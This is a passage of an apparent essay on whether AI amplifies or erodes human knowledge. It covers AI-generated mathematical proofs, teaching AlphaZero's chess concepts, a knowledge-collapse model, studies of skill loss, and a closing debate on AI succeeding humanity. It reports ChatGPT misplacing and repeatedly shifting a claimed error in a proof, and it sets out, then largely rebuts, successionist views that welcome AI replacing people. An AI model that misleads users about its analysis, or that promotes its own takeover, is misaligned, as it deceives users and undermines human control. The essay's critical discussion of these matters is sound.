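Doğan also asks why we should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without learning to explain them. If it learns to do both, the shortage of explanations could be temporary. Solving a problem might still not be a good measure of human understanding, but a solution could come with an explanation that people can learn from.

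Gowers agrees with much of the declaration and thinks that mathematics faces a crisis. He refused to sign it mainly because he doesn't accept that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians do solve problems mainly in order to understand, but others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds of people, and he doesn't want to tell many of his colleagues that their temperament is wrong. OpenAI has given him early access to some of its models and free access to others, but has never paid him.

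If Gowers is right about mathematicians, the medallists have described one of the field's aims as if everyone shared it. However, people who love solving problems may have even more to lose from AI than those who want to understand theorems, because they can study a machine's proof but can no longer be the first to prove the result. Gowers's research group in Cambridge had been studying how people prove theorems in order to make computers do it. Language models succeeded without the group's insights, which removed one of the main reasons for the work. He still thinks it is valuable to understand how people find proofs.

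Gowers suspects that most signatories worry more about the understanding mathematicians share than about what any individual understands. András Juhász of the University of Oxford wants to protect people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but doesn't want to keep problems unsolved "merely to protect a familiar way of working" (Proofs and Prompts, *AI and Mathematics*, 2026). If mathematicians can still learn from problems that machines have solved, they need time to study the solutions and someone to explain them, but they don't need the companies to stop.

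### Turning proofs into explanations

At a Stanford symposium in spring 2026, Tao proposed that people have understood a proof if someone can "give a talk about it and take questions". He calls the necessary work *proof digestion*, which includes streamlining a proof, explaining it and connecting it to earlier results and future questions, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told the same audience that people might be able to outsource thinking within a few years but could never outsource understanding.

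Digesting a proof takes much longer than producing one with AI. Mint's columnist says it takes years rather than hours. If machines keep producing proofs at the rate they did in October, mathematicians will have to leave most of them unread. That need not matter if people can tell which ones deserve their attention, but bad writing makes this difficult. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, thinks the AI proofs she has examined "bury the ideas". She blames the models' training, which teaches them to find answers but not to help people understand those answers.

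Training a model to explain proofs is harder than training it to write them, because the proof checker Lean can verify a proof, but no program can check whether a reader has understood it. A developer might ask readers to rate explanations, but they could easily prefer one that only made them feel they had understood. Testing whether they could solve a new problem afterwards would be better, but it takes far more human time than checking a proof in Lean.

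Machine explanations can also mislead. The set theorist Asaf Karagila describes how ChatGPT claimed there was a mistake in a proof. When he objected, it agreed and placed the mistake in a subtler part of the argument. The answers that followed confused him more and more. This is one anecdote, and another model might have done better, but a less expert reader might have believed the first answer.

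In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), Arpan Sadhukhan, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Technology Dharwad, worries that AI will keep adding impressive mathematics while people lose the desire, the chance or the skill to follow it. Even perfect explanations wouldn't help if nobody had a reason to read them. Sadhukhan discloses that ChatGPT helped him organise and draft the essay.

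In a Boston Review essay, a mathematician suggests that his colleagues often say they seek "understanding" because it sounds more respectable than earning a living by playing. The public would have little reason to pay for play alone, but understanding also has practical uses. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician with 45 years' experience gives the example of modern MRI scanners, which need far fewer measurements than older ones because researchers worked out how to exploit the similarities between scans. They needed deep knowledge of several areas of mathematics to see that this was possible.

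Sometimes people can't understand a result because a company hasn't released it. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that *Yang–Mills theory*, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026) reports that Martin Bridson of the Clay Institute fears people may one day be unable to understand research without paying for a chatbot. Tao adds that Anthropic pays mathematicians to write up its models' solutions, so the company chooses who explains them. These obstacles are separate from the difficulty of the mathematics, and the companies could remove them by publishing.

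### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The best evidence that people can learn ideas found only in a machine comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players didn't have (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in PNAS in 2025). AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so no person gave it names or explanations for what it found.

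When AlphaZero considers a position, its neural network turns the board into long lists of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that positions further along the direction show more of the concept. They worked in several steps:

1. They searched for directions that could account for AlphaZero's plans. To keep each concept simple, they minimised the sum of the absolute values of the numbers describing it, which makes many of them zero.
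2. They kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI system that didn't already have them, and that helped it choose moves.
3. They compared AlphaZero's games with human games and kept only concepts containing information that the human games lacked.
4. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for people.

In one puzzle, most players would continue their attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

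Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments indicated that they understood the plans behind them. Nobody had words for the new concepts, so the grandmasters learned mainly from well-chosen examples, which partly made up for the lack of an explanation.

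Four players are too few to show how well the method works in general. The grandmasters were also unusually well prepared to learn, which is partly why Schut and colleagues chose them. The study measured whether they chose the same moves as AlphaZero in selected positions, not whether they won more games. The training was never likely to make them as strong as machines, since even grandmasters who study with the best programs still lose to them. Such study has improved grandmasters' understanding, but machines remain the main source of new ideas about chess.

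Similar methods might help scientists. If the microbiologist's program relied on some unknown property of compounds, researchers could look for it inside the program and show her compounds that have it. She could then suggest what the property is and design an experiment to test her idea. Testing would be slower than in chess, because AlphaZero can judge any position in moments, while she would have to wait for bacteria to grow. She might also find that the property was an accident of the program's training data.

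### The limits of human capacity

People might be unable to understand some machine knowledge, however well it was explained. Aeon's essay compares people to the cleverest chimpanzee, which could never learn general relativity. It also cites the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that people couldn't understand a lion even if it could talk. Machines that chose their own questions and invented their own mathematics might produce a science that makes sense only from their point of view. Following that science might also require thinking about many complex things at once.

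Deutsch's argument that people can understand anything explicable suggests that they can understand what machines discover, though it can't rule out explanations with too many parts to keep in mind. The comparison with chimpanzees, who can't understand physics, is also weaker than it looks. When a subject is too hard for people, they read an introduction, write down what they don't follow and ask colleagues, none of which a chimpanzee can do.

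Schut and colleagues showed that people can learn some of what AlphaZero learned, but whether people can understand the rest, which could be much larger, is still an open question. The researchers selected concepts that were simple and teachable, and they acknowledge that their method may miss concepts the network represents in a more complicated way.

A limit on human capacity is hard to recognise, because a subject that nobody can understand looks much like one that nobody has explained well. If AI systems could repeatedly teach an idea to one another while the best human experts failed to learn it from any explanation, however long they studied, that would be some evidence of a limit. The mathematical results of 2026 provide no such evidence. Experts have had only weeks or months to study most of them, and they have already found shorter accounts of the longest proof.

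## Does relying on AI weaken people's own ability to know?

The mathematicians who shortened the Riemann proof had spent years proving theorems themselves. If AI does that work from now on, fewer people may learn enough to follow, check or correct its results, and amplification would erode the expertise it depends on. In an economic model from February 2026, a whole society could lose its knowledge this way, and several studies have found that individuals learn less or lose skill when they rely on AI. But Go players got better after programs overtook them, so the effect seems to depend heavily on how people use AI.

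### The knowledge-collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes *general knowledge*, which a community can share, from *context-specific knowledge*, which concerns one person's situation. A doctor needs general knowledge of how diseases work and specific knowledge of the patient in front of her. When she works through a difficult case, she learns about both. She benefits from treating the patient correctly, but what she adds to general knowledge mostly benefits other doctors, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to think.

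The model measures knowledge by its *precision*, which is higher when an estimate is likely to be closer to the truth. Let *X* be the precision of the community's general knowledge and *Y* the precision of the doctor's knowledge of her own case. Then

*Y* = *Y*<sub>0</sub> + *ae* + τ

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is what she knows at the start, *e* is her effort, *a* is how much she learns from each unit of it, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice.

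She needs both estimates to be close enough to the truth. An estimate with precision *p* is close enough with probability *G*(*p*), which is 68 per cent when *p* is 1, 95 per cent when it is 4 and 99.7 per cent when it is 9. In the simplest version of the model, her expected payoff is

*G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*) − *e*<sup>α</sup>/α

The last term is the burden of effort, and α determines how steeply it rises. Because the first two terms are multiplied together, a perfect description of the patient is worthless if nobody knows how diseases work.

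The doctor works until a little more effort would cost as much as it gained her:

*a* × *G*(*X*) × *g*(*Y*) = *e*<sup>α−1</sup>

Here *g*(*Y*) is the improvement in her chance of being right from a little more precision. It shrinks as *Y* grows. Raising *Y* from 1 to 4 adds 27 percentage points to her chance of being right, but raising it from 4 to 9 adds only about 4. Accurate AI advice raises *Y*, so she has less to gain from thinking and does less of it. Her choice is reasonable, because the AI already supplies most of what her effort would have given her.

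Meanwhile general knowledge goes out of date, as new diseases and treatments appear. It changes from one period to the next according to

1/*X*<sub>next</sub> = 1/(*X* + *bne*) + *v*

where *n* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *b* is how much each unit of their effort adds, and *v* is how fast the world changes. Suppose, for illustration, that *X* is 4 and *v* is 0.1. If people's effort adds 6, *X* rises to 5. If they rely on AI and add only 1, *X* falls to about 3.3. Specific knowledge is then worth less, so people make even less effort in the next period.

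### The tipping point

Whether this decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to rewards. The *elasticity* of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the critical value of ε is 4. When *X* is very small, maintaining it takes effort proportional to *X*<sup>2</sup>, while people make an effort proportional to *X*<sup>ε/2</sup>. If ε is 6, each halving of *X* cuts the required effort to a quarter but actual effort to an eighth, so people fall further and further short. If ε is 2, actual effort falls only by half, so it eventually exceeds what is required and knowledge recovers.

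With an elasticity above 4, a community can still settle at a high level of general knowledge if it starts with enough and AI isn't too accurate. More accurate AI lowers that level and raises the minimum the community must start with. Once the two meet, any further gain in accuracy makes general knowledge dwindle to nothing, however much the community started with. A small improvement in AI could therefore eventually cause an enormous loss. With an elasticity below 4, this collapse doesn't happen, but more accurate AI still leaves the community with less general knowledge.

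People may therefore be best off with AI of intermediate accuracy. More accurate advice helps them immediately, but further improvements help less once the advice is nearly always right. Meanwhile, each further loss of general knowledge does more harm because less is left. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on what people know at the start, long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to some point, which may be zero, and falls beyond it.

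They suggest that a regulator could hold AI at the best level of accuracy by adding noise to its advice, but a slight misjudgement could cause the collapse. When very many people pool their knowledge, the best accuracy is 1/α of the critical accuracy, beyond which knowledge collapses. Collapse is a danger only when α is below 1.25, and the best accuracy is then more than 80 per cent of the critical one. Helping people share what they learn is safer, since in the model it always raises welfare.

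### Objections to the model

The model contains no data, and nobody has measured the elasticity that its most alarming result depends on. That result requires a value above 4, which is very high. At that level, a 10 per cent fall in the reward for studying would lead people to study over a third less. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, argue that doctors, lawyers and engineers have other reasons to keep learning, such as licences, legal liability and their reputations. They expect effort to fall more sharply where people work only for the result and nobody monitors how they get it.

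The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although AlphaFold's protein structures are a counterexample. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model so that AI contributes a fixed amount. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. Kallel and El Louadi let the contribution grow as AI improves, and general knowledge can then grow too. The mathematical results of 2026 make this more plausible, at least where a computer can check the answers. But avoiding the collapse this way would be succession rather than amplification, because machines would have taken over making the discoveries.

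AI might also help people share more of what they learn, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this preserves general knowledge only if sharing improves fast enough to make up for people's reduced effort.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is identical and lives for only one period. Real communities include experienced people who devote themselves to passing on what they know. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whom some anthropologists credit with helping humans evolve long lives. Such people would keep teaching even if their younger colleagues could get advice from a machine, and a small, steady contribution from them would be enough to keep general knowledge above zero.

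This is a good reply to the prediction of total collapse. But a retired surgeon can teach only because she once did many operations herself, and today's teachers might have no successors if AI takes over junior work. Catalini and colleagues argue that automating this work removes the practice through which people become experts, just when society needs experts to check what machines do.

People have worried about such losses before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Kallel and El Louadi think the long record of such warnings proving wrong should make people more sceptical of the one about AI. But they point out that writing and printing stored and spread people's reasoning, while AI agents can do the reasoning instead.

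Some evidence suggests that people are sharing less. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. This fits the model, but programmers may still be working through the same problems in private chats and company documents. Nobody has yet observed the whole loop, in which people contribute less, general knowledge shrinks, and people contribute even less as a result.

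### Pupils with a chatbot

Studies of individuals test an earlier step in the argument, whether people learn less when AI helps them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions, on topics that made up about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics.

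Some pupils practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used teachers' advice about each problem and gave hints rather than answers. During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Compared with pupils who had practised without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower, and those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same.

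The safeguards largely prevented the harm, but even a very large improvement in practice scores brought no clear benefit in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have been misled about both programs. The experiment covered one school, one subject and a 2023 model, so it can't show what years of use would do.

AI help can improve learning, though. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people in four areas of mathematics. Those who received worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, while those without help improved by less than 2 per cent. Hints from human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's solutions, but that difference could have been due to chance. The participants were given explanations to study, whereas the Turkish pupils could just ask GPT Base for the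 answer.

### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

On the 27-point test, the programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower than those without it, a gap of about two letter grades, and they weren't significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and had to work out how to fix them. This matters for amplification because people who supervise AI-written code need to be able to find its errors.

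Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
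| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Let AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Programmers who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored far higher on the quiz. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Those keener to learn may have asked better questions and would perhaps have scored higher anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it couldn't measure what people would remember months later. Tamkin works for Anthropic and Shen did the research on its fellowship programme, but Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had little to gain from this result.

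People seem strongly tempted to delegate to AI. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice patterns suggested AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to two major international contests. The likely explanation for this exception is that such contests select people who use AI to support their practice rather than to avoid it. However, these findings are correlational, and the researchers had to infer AI use from practice records.

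### Doctors after AI arrives

Pupils and programmers may fail to acquire a skill, and experienced people could lose one they already have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such loss. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, involved 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI system that points out suspicious areas.

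The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of the 648 after. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

If the doctors did get worse, they did so surprisingly quickly. But the study wasn't randomized, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. It also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because AI might find more additional adenomas than the doctors miss through lost skill. That loss would matter most when the system was unavailable or wrong.

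Longer studies are rare. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the datasets with millions of records of AI use don't measure learning, while the experiments that do have at most about a thousand participants.

### Productive scientists and narrower science

AI may benefit individual scientists while the scientific community loses something. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026), in *Nature*, used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6 per cent smaller range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists.

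One likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws scientists towards questions that already have them. The *Leiden Declaration* expressed a similar fear about mathematics. A scientist who switches to a data-rich topic gains papers and citations, and she has little reason to consider the neglected topic she left. Acemoglu's doctors similarly ignore their contribution to medicine.

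Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so the figures don't show that AI triples anyone's output. The narrowing is also small, and much of the research used machine learning from before chatbots. AI agents could worsen the narrowing by following the same popular leads, or reduce it by making neglected questions easier to explore.

### Go after AlphaGo

In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. By the program's estimate, a person would have chosen its most famous move about once in 10,000 times. People began to play better after that, though they might have given up on finding good moves themselves.

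Shin and colleagues (2023), in PNAS, used a superhuman Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these new moves became associated with better play.

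*Computers and chess masters* describes two other studies that help explain the improvement. One found that the quality of play was fairly stable until a free program of the same kind came out in 2017. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points, with younger players improving most. The other compared Korean players who could use such a program with players in the army who couldn't. Only those with access improved significantly, which is good evidence that the program caused the change.

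The players may partly have been copying the programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that people's moves have matched a program's much more often since 2017. But a Go game soon reaches a position that neither player has seen before, where memorised moves are little help. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites Shin and colleagues' argument that the programs have improved players' reasoning and encouraged them to innovate.

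Go players study with AI but have to compete without it. In the knowledge-collapse model's terms, programs add to *X*, the general knowledge of Go, while τ is zero during a match, so players still have a strong incentive to think for themselves. They also get fast, reliable feedback on any move they try. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's chess puzzles had the same advantages. Few jobs offer them, and *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a rare example of machines' discoveries changing how people solve problems. Even in Go, people have improved but remain far behind the programs.

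### Using AI without losing the skill

People in these studies did best when they did some of the thinking themselves. The more successful programmers asked why the code worked, and the Go players ultimately had to find their own moves. Results were worst when AI supplied the step people were supposed to be learning. Programmers who retyped the AI's code learned no more than those who pasted it.

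This advice is harder to follow when AI helps automatically. An endoscopist can't ask for hints if the system marks every suspicious area as soon as it appears. She could do some examinations without it, but patients might reasonably object if the system finds more adenomas than she does. A simulator would let her practise without putting patients at risk.

People also need a reason to take the slower route. Go tournaments and programming contests reward what people can do alone, but most employers reward finished work. A junior programmer who spends extra time understanding her code may look less productive than a colleague who doesn't, because the benefit may not show until something breaks.

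People don't have to learn everything for themselves, however. Copying others is easier, but copiers discover nothing new, so in a changing world a population that includes them may do no better on average than one without them. This is known as *Rogers' paradox*. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation in which people could also copy an AI system. The paradox remained unless people went back and learned for themselves whenever copying failed. That requires noticing when the AI is wrong, and Shen and Tamkin's AI users had fallen furthest behind in finding errors.

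## Would it be good or bad for AI to succeed humanity?

If people stop doing research because AI does it better, how much they lose depends on why it matters that people know things. Successionists would accept or welcome AI taking over research, and some would be content for it to replace people altogether. Someone could accept the first without the second, gladly leaving discovery to machines but still wanting people to decide how to use the results. She could even let machines govern, because they wouldn't take bribes, and still believe that a world without people or animals would be worthless. The most radical successionists think a universe containing only AI systems could be better than this one.

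### AI systems as descendants

In *Mind Children*, Moravec compared people to ageing parents whose machine offspring eventually leave to seek their own fortunes. The comparison suggests an argument:

1. People expect later generations to replace them, and most are glad of it.
2. Parents want to hand down knowledge, values and a way of life more than genes, which is why they can love an adopted child as much as any other.
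3. AI systems learn from human writing and could inherit all of this.
4. So people have as much reason to welcome AI heirs as to welcome grandchildren.

The economist Robin Hanson adds that human descendants will change too. People living 10,000 years from now may have values that seem as strange to us as any machine's.

Sutton extends the comparison to control. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay, reports that he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, he replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports that David A. Price, who wrote the essay, calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics".

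Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to be proud of AI systems as their offspring or horrified by them, and he recommends pride. Living things are *replicators*, which make copies of themselves without understanding how they work, so parents can produce an intelligent child without any theory of intelligence. Designers would understand their AI systems and could improve them deliberately, and those systems could design others. Sutton ranks this change from replication to design with the appearance of stars, planets and life. His account of design doesn't fit today's AI systems very well, since their developers don't fully understand them either.

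### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts a podcast about life after humanity, wants people to build a *worthy successor*, an AI so capable and morally valuable that they would gladly let it determine the future of life in their place. His two main criteria are consciousness and *autopoiesis*, the ability to keep creating and extending oneself. He thinks a successor should keep gaining new powers, which help it survive and discover new kinds of value. He calls the whole range of these powers *potentia*. He doesn't welcome every kind of succession, and his conversation with the writer Robert Wright (2026) covered scenarios to avoid.

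One argument for succession is that AI could create more value than people can. If evolution had stopped at mice, there would have been no music or astronomy, and most people would call that a loss. Human senses and brains have limits too. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* describes the transhumanist hope that technology will give people colours, sounds and feelings they have no words for. An AI might go much further, live for millions of years and spread to thousands of planets. If it was good that evolution went beyond mice, it might also be good for AI to go beyond people.

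In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether people were the best carrier. The audience applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, objected that AI could remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

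Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that he wanted people to merge with AI and then let it control its own evolution, though only a select group would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if nobody survived. He said the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they had learned from human text.

Samuel argues that successionism is becoming highly influential. She points out that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy attended Faggella's event. She also cites the investors who support *effective accelerationism*, a movement that wants advanced AI as fast as possible and whose founder says it has no particular allegiance to biology. This evidence shows that successionists have access to powerful people, but not how many of those people agree with them. Faggella chose the event's guests, who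 also included Carson.

### Making peace with it

Sutton's belief that succession is inevitable suggests another reason not to fight it. If people can't prevent succession, effort spent trying would be wasted, and they might do better to work on what sort of AI comes after them.

Sutton told Patel that people may have less control to lose than they imagine, because most have never had any say over nuclear weapons and have had little over their own governments. He thinks humanity's record is poor, which makes him more open to change. He also finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one's own way, because other people want different futures and this leads to conflict. He would rather people focus on their families and their own goals.

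Even if succession is inevitable, it may not be good. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, which is inevitable but bad for anyone living here. Patel gave the example of Russia under the last tsar, where someone who wanted change would still need to know what kind before supporting a revolution. Sutton can accept this because he thinks succession could go well or badly and that people should try to make it go well. Inevitability is then a reason to prepare for succession, but any reason to welcome it must come from the comparison with children or from the successor's greater value.

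The dying woman also has to be right about her diagnosis. If her illness is treatable, giving up treatment to write her will could kill her. Sutton's four steps are open to considerable doubt, and an engineer who believes somebody will build a successor anyway has one less reason to refuse to build it.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

People may want humanity to continue without having to show that humans are the best possible beings, just as a mother can rescue her own child from a fire without proving that the child is cleverer than the one next door. Samuel argues that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

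Critics of successionism give the example of a woman who loves a forest. When asked why, she mentions the smell, the birds and the sound of the leaves. A successionist offers her plastic plants and drones that provide more of each. She doesn't want them, even if she can't name the feature they lack. Attempts to reduce everything valuable to one quantity have the same problem. For example, a standard measure of complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could produce something, and random noise scores highest on it.

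A successionist can reply that plastic plants are a poor example of a better forest. A good designer might offer someone attached to her local wood a forest with giant redwoods, walnut trees, fireflies and no mosquitoes. She might well prefer it to her own wood, which loggers have probably cut down several times. This is a fair reply, but it relies on her judgment of which forest is better. If people are to judge AI successors in the same way, their attachments count after all.

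Loyalty to one's own kind also has an ugly history, since racists have defended it. Samuel recalls that in 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for opposing a takeover by digital minds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar charge by Hanson in his 2024 essays on otherness and control, and replies that people who fear AI mostly fear what it would value and do, not the silicon it runs on. A person can object to someone trying to kill her without being prejudiced against the group the attacker belongs to.

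Seeing AI as humanity's offspring doesn't guarantee that succession would be good. Patel pointed out to Sutton that the Nazis were human, yet people would be alarmed to hand power to a generation of Nazis. He suggested teaching AI systems honesty and integrity, as parents teach their children without planning their whole lives. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone can agree on, but accepted that people might teach general principles.

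Carlsmith also raises a problem for those who want only human values to prevail. If a sufficiently powerful AI with slightly different values would ruin the future, another person with slightly different values and the same power might ruin it too. Someone loyal to humanity could then end up loyal only to themselves. Carlsmith's answer draws on habits that help people with different values live together, such as respecting boundaries and compromising, and he thinks people should extend some of them to AI.

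These habits also help answer the objection that partiality defeats itself. According to this objection, if people may pursue their own goals without justifying them, so may an engineer who wants to build a successor, and so may the successor. But someone's right to defend her house doesn't give her a right to take her neighbour's. It is harder to say who has done wrong if people lose their influence gradually, through millions of sales and contracts that violate nobody's rights.

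### A successor without experiences

An AI might do everything people do and feel nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a technologically advanced world with nobody to enjoy it as a Disneyland without children. Faggella agrees that such a successor would be unworthy, since consciousness is one of his criteria. But it is hard to tell whether an AI is conscious. Language models learn from human descriptions of feelings, so a model could describe grief convincingly whether or not it felt any.

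Some successionists are confident about successors they admit they can't predict. The accelerationist known as Lumpenspace puts the chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity at 30 per cent, and is fine with that. In *AI Superseding Humanity is a GOOD Thing*, a debate with Shapira, he said he didn't know what morality a superintelligence would have, only that its goals wouldn't be boring, so he was sure it wouldn't fill the universe with paperclips. But boredom is a human trait, and an AI can do something repetitive without it, as AlphaZero did when it played millions of games of chess against itself.

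A defender of greater value can argue the gamble is still worth taking. Suppose a future run by people is worth 1, a future run by a conscious successor is worth 1,000, and a future run by an unconscious one is worth nothing. Even if the successor has only a 1 per cent chance of being conscious, handing over now has an expected value of 10, ten times that of keeping people in charge.

However, people could wait to find out whether the successor is conscious and hand over only if it is. The expected value would then be 10.99. Spending a thousand years on the question would use only a millionth of a billion-year future. So even someone who accepts these numbers should prefer to wait, provided that people can eventually find out and can keep the choice open until then.

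Waiting could also cause enormous suffering if AI systems are already conscious, or soon will be, and people keep them in service. This is a serious reason to study AI welfare and perhaps to build fewer such systems, but people could treat AI systems well without handing them control of the world.

### Consent

Nobody has asked the eight billion people alive today whether they want a successor. A surgeon may not kill one patient and use her organs to save five others, even if the result would be better overall, and successionists who accept human extinction seem to propose something similar on a far larger scale. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, calling this "a very important point", but that is hard to reconcile with his belief that succession will happen whatever people want.

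One reply to the objection that people haven't consented to succession is that nobody consents to the next generation either, and no country voted on whether to invent electricity. But children don't usually kill their parents, and people who disliked what electricity did to their towns could still pass laws about it. Even a majority vote for succession might not be enough, because a majority can reasonably decide everyone's taxes but could hardly be justified in voting to kill the minority.

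People could also consent individually. Suppose that in fifty years someone finds Claude so wise and kind that he would rather leave the world to it than have children. If everybody freely made the same choice, humanity would end without anyone's rights being violated. The objection from consent would then depend on whether the choice was free, because a company could design an AI to make people feel this way.

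AI companies consult the public about some things. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project brought together around 1,000 Americans to help update Claude's constitution, a document on how the model should behave. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that companies ask people how they would adjust AI but never whether it should exist. It responded to an Axios report from November 2026, based on unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei denied believing people should surrender their free will to AI and said legitimate democratic processes must govern it.

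### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks successionism spreads partly because it is comforting. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he argues that people close to AGI development feel a strong tension between the work and its dangers, and are drawn to stories in which they are the heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. Some tell themselves that it is better for responsible people to build AGI first, while others conclude that it would be fine for AI to replace humanity.

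Readers objected that this avoids the arguments. One noted that the economist Tyler Cowen has similarly attributed fear of AI to the pleasure of possessing a secret and important insight. In the comments on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit replied that many ideas spread because they are useful or predict things well, but that successionism is neither useful nor predictive. He added that ethics is so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses.

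If he is right, successionism should be more common among people who work closer to AGI, which a survey could check. But successionism could still be true, and a researcher who adopted it to feel better about her job might have a good argument for it.

### Accepting some successors

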